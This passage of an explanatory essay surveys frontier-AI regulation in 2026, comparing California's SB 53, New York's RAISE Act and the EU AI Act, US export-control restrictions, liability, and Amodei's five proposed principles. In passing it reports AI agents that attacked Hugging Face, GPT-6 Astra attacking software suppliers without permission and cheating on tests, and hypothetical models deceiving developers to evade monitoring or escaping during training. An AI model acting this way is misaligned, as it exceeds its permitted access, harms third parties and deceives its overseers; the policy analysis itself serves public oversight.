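| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model; outside audits are optional | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
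| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same documents; outside audits are optional | Yes, much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Under the code, a framework and model reports for the European Commission, with public summaries where needed, and usually an outside evaluation | Yes, but the Commission sees the new version and the Act's own duties still apply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

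Illinois's SB 315 follows the pattern of the California and New York laws but also requires outside evaluation. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition.

None of these laws includes all of Ayres and Braithwaite's second step. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, but no official has to approve the framework first. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, as Anthropic seems to have done with the thinner framework it wrote for SB 53. California also protects employees who report dangers, but Ayres and Braithwaite would require the head of compliance to report them.

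The EU comes closest to making company restraint enforceable. A company that signs its code of practice gives the Commission its full safety framework and agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if the risks are acceptable. This restores a version of the promise to stop, which several companies have weakened elsewhere. The company still decides what counts as acceptable, but the Commission can demand information, test the model itself, and order the company to reduce the risks or withdraw the model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must comply with the AI Act in some other way.

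The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $65 billion by August, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to concern any board, at nearly $2 billion on a year's revenue of that size.

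Even that might not be enough to slow a race. In the two-company example with a disaster costing each company 100, a fine had to exceed 27 before going slow was the better choice whatever the rival did. A 3% fine on the fast company's income of 80 would be only 2.4. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the power to stop a release matters more than the power to fine.

The laws also leave out some events that people might expect them to cover. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law would cover such an attack only if it met another part of the definition, for example if a model deceived its developer to get around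 monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 could still help settle disputes like the one OpenAI had over GPT-5.3-Codex. When a company and its critics disagree about what a safeguard requires, the attorney general can ask a court to decide, as long as the safeguard is in the framework the company published under the law.

The state laws may not last. In a December 2025 executive order, the administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws it considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state laws.

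### What the US government did in June 2026

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation until Anthropic announced Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said officials were studying an order under which companies would release models like Mythos only "after they've been proven safe". In May, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering a formal government review before release. But President Trump postponed the order because he disliked parts of it. The version he issued in June made the review voluntary (Alberto, 2026, *How Anthropic Courted Trump*).

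Alberto thinks the two versions are the same in practice, since a company that refuses a review will look as though it is hiding something. Companies do face that pressure, especially if they want government contracts. But it only gets the model tested, and the order doesn't require the company to act on bad results.

On 10 June, Amodei called for more than this, writing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed mandatory tests, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Two days later the government restricted his company's newest models, using export controls rather than any AI law.

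*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to the models on national security grounds, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute.

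So the government already had the power to stop a release, but it had no published standard for using that power. When it lifted the restrictions, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or the companies had just negotiated well. The restrictions also affected people who had no part in the negotiations. Kahn notes that the British government began to study what losing access to American models would do to Britain's economy and security.

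### Laws that already apply

On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it follows a safety framework when it doesn't, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. A voluntary promise can therefore have some legal force, although this gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague.

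In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argues that existing law applies to AI companies, though their executives describe a legal vacuum. She points out that product liability law covers defective products, that courts can hold executives personally liable, and that several judges have already let lawsuits against AI companies proceed. She also wants mandatory testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest companies.

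David Sacks wants far less regulation than Khan but also relies on liability. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous claims, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models. He concluded that the companies have good business reasons to slow down and need no approval scheme. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU is making liability stricter as well, under new rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

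Liability probably works well for ordinary harms, such as a model deleting a customer's files. It works badly for catastrophes because courts act only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for the damage. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. He also says obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued if it was careless.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law on frontier companies. The details below come mainly from Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) and from summaries by Diario TI and in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

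1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when its staff start using it, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or a private organisation with a government licence, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
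3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After finishing a much more capable model, a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later frontier models. Safety work would probably be exempt, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing.** An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set levels of capability and the protections that each level requires. It could block any model that passed a level without them, even if the model posed no immediate danger.

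He wants a law mainly because a single company's "defection" from voluntary rules could endanger the public, even if all the others were perfectly safe. DNA suppliers' voluntary screening has the same weakness.

He had another reason in June 2025, when he argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Companies were then publishing their safety policies voluntarily, but he warned that their incentives might change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. This was a good prediction, because within a year four leading companies, including his own, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

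The fourth principle would be the most novel. As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the amount of work a company lost would depend on how much better the new model was. During a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company would lose about 12 to 18 days of work at the old speed if the new model made researchers 20% faster than the old one, and 60 to 90 days if it doubled their speed.

But a company could avoid the wait by building several slightly better models instead of a single much better one, unless the agency measured progress over a longer period. Someone would also have to check that researchers weren't using the exemption for safety work to make models more capable.

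The fifth principle needs a measure of capability and a number for each level. Amodei doesn't give one, just as OpenAI didn't give a number for its perplexity limit. He would rather have the agency block particular models than cap the computing power companies use.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would change much on their own. He writes on thezvi that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed nothing important, and that the major companies already test their models. Whether these rules have any effect would depend largely on who reads the reports and whether that person can stop a release.

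Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks has made this charge since October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state laws that hurt startups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). He repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that tests and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that businesses building many small custom models could not.

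Vice President JD Vance had raised a similar suspicion at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

The economics behind this objection are sound. An audit that costs $5 million is trivial to a company with revenue of $65 billion but could ruin one with revenue of $10 million. Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains can comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants can. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks the public is clearly better off with the rules.

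Amodei replies that his proposals would apply only to frontier companies, and that Anthropic has often supported exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. The proposed waiting period would also burden leading companies the most, because a company that is catching up and has not yet built a more capable model would have nothing to wait for. A market leader that only wanted to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to request such a rule.

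The details of a bill matter more than essays about it, however. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, quotes a critic who says Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft that defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations. He puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. If he is right, the draft would cover companies well behind the frontier unless it also had a revenue threshold like California's.

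Diario TI describes a second discrepancy. Anthropic's draft bill in October would have overridden state laws, while Amodei's essay a month later said states should be free to go further than a federal law. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thinks the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever its essays recommend. If he is right, the public should worry that Anthropic will get rules too weak to restrain it, which is a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes.

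Exempting small developers is also risky, because a threshold high enough to exempt every startup may leave out some models that could help a criminal. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A reasonable compromise would be to base the duties on tests of what a model can do and have the government pay for small companies' first round of testing.

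### Expertise and foreign rivals

Sacks says a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", with models waiting for approval the way Americans queue for driving licences at state offices. A queue could form even with few companies to regulate, since Google alone launched four models that autumn. An agency could shorten it by testing the underlying model once and then checking only what the company changed in each later version.

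Critics also doubt that officials understand the technology well enough. Hot Air argues that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies and the organisations close to them has the necessary expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is evidence against this. Its tests found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission far more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI's own test had found that Astra cheated less. Hiring people with this expertise is expensive, and an agency would have to compete with the companies for them. Without them, it could end up relying on the companies' employees to do the checking, as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on the manufacturer's employees with the 737 MAX.

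The hardest objection, which Sacks raises, is that China will not accept the same constraints. Hot Air reports that one of the best Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules show that China is willing to regulate AI, but they do not slow the development of more capable models.

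The EU Act reaches some foreign developers because it applies to any company that sells a covered model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But no American or European law can stop a Chinese company from training a model at home, and once the company publishes the weights, a ban on selling the model would be hard to enforce. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and the copying of American models. These controls could preserve some of the American lead and give American companies time to be careful, but they would not make Chinese developers careful. The case for a strict American law is therefore stronger for dangers that start inside American companies, such as a model that escapes during training, than for misuse of a model that anyone can download.

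### What law still needs from companies

Regulators get most of their information from companies. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send California a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, but they write the summary themselves. An official who reads it cannot easily tell whether the company tested its models at their full ability or left out a model that only a few employees know about. Evaluators embedded in companies and protected whistleblowers would help, but even METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see everything.

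Companies have to notice a problem before they can report it. A reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI realise sooner that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A legal duty to monitor agents during training might have, but only if OpenAI had engineers who could build working monitors. A law can also require a company to secure its weights or make its models reliable, but if nobody knows how to do either well enough, the law can only make the company wait until somebody does.

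Congress may not pass such a law soon. By 2 December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for pacing, it had passed nothing on the subject. Sacks still held that safety was up to developers, and told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto any regulation they pass, and that enough Republicans might vote to override the veto but probably won't. Even if a law passed, an agency would need time to hire experts and set its first thresholds. For now, Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only version of the speed limit known to be in use, and Anthropic can end it at any time.
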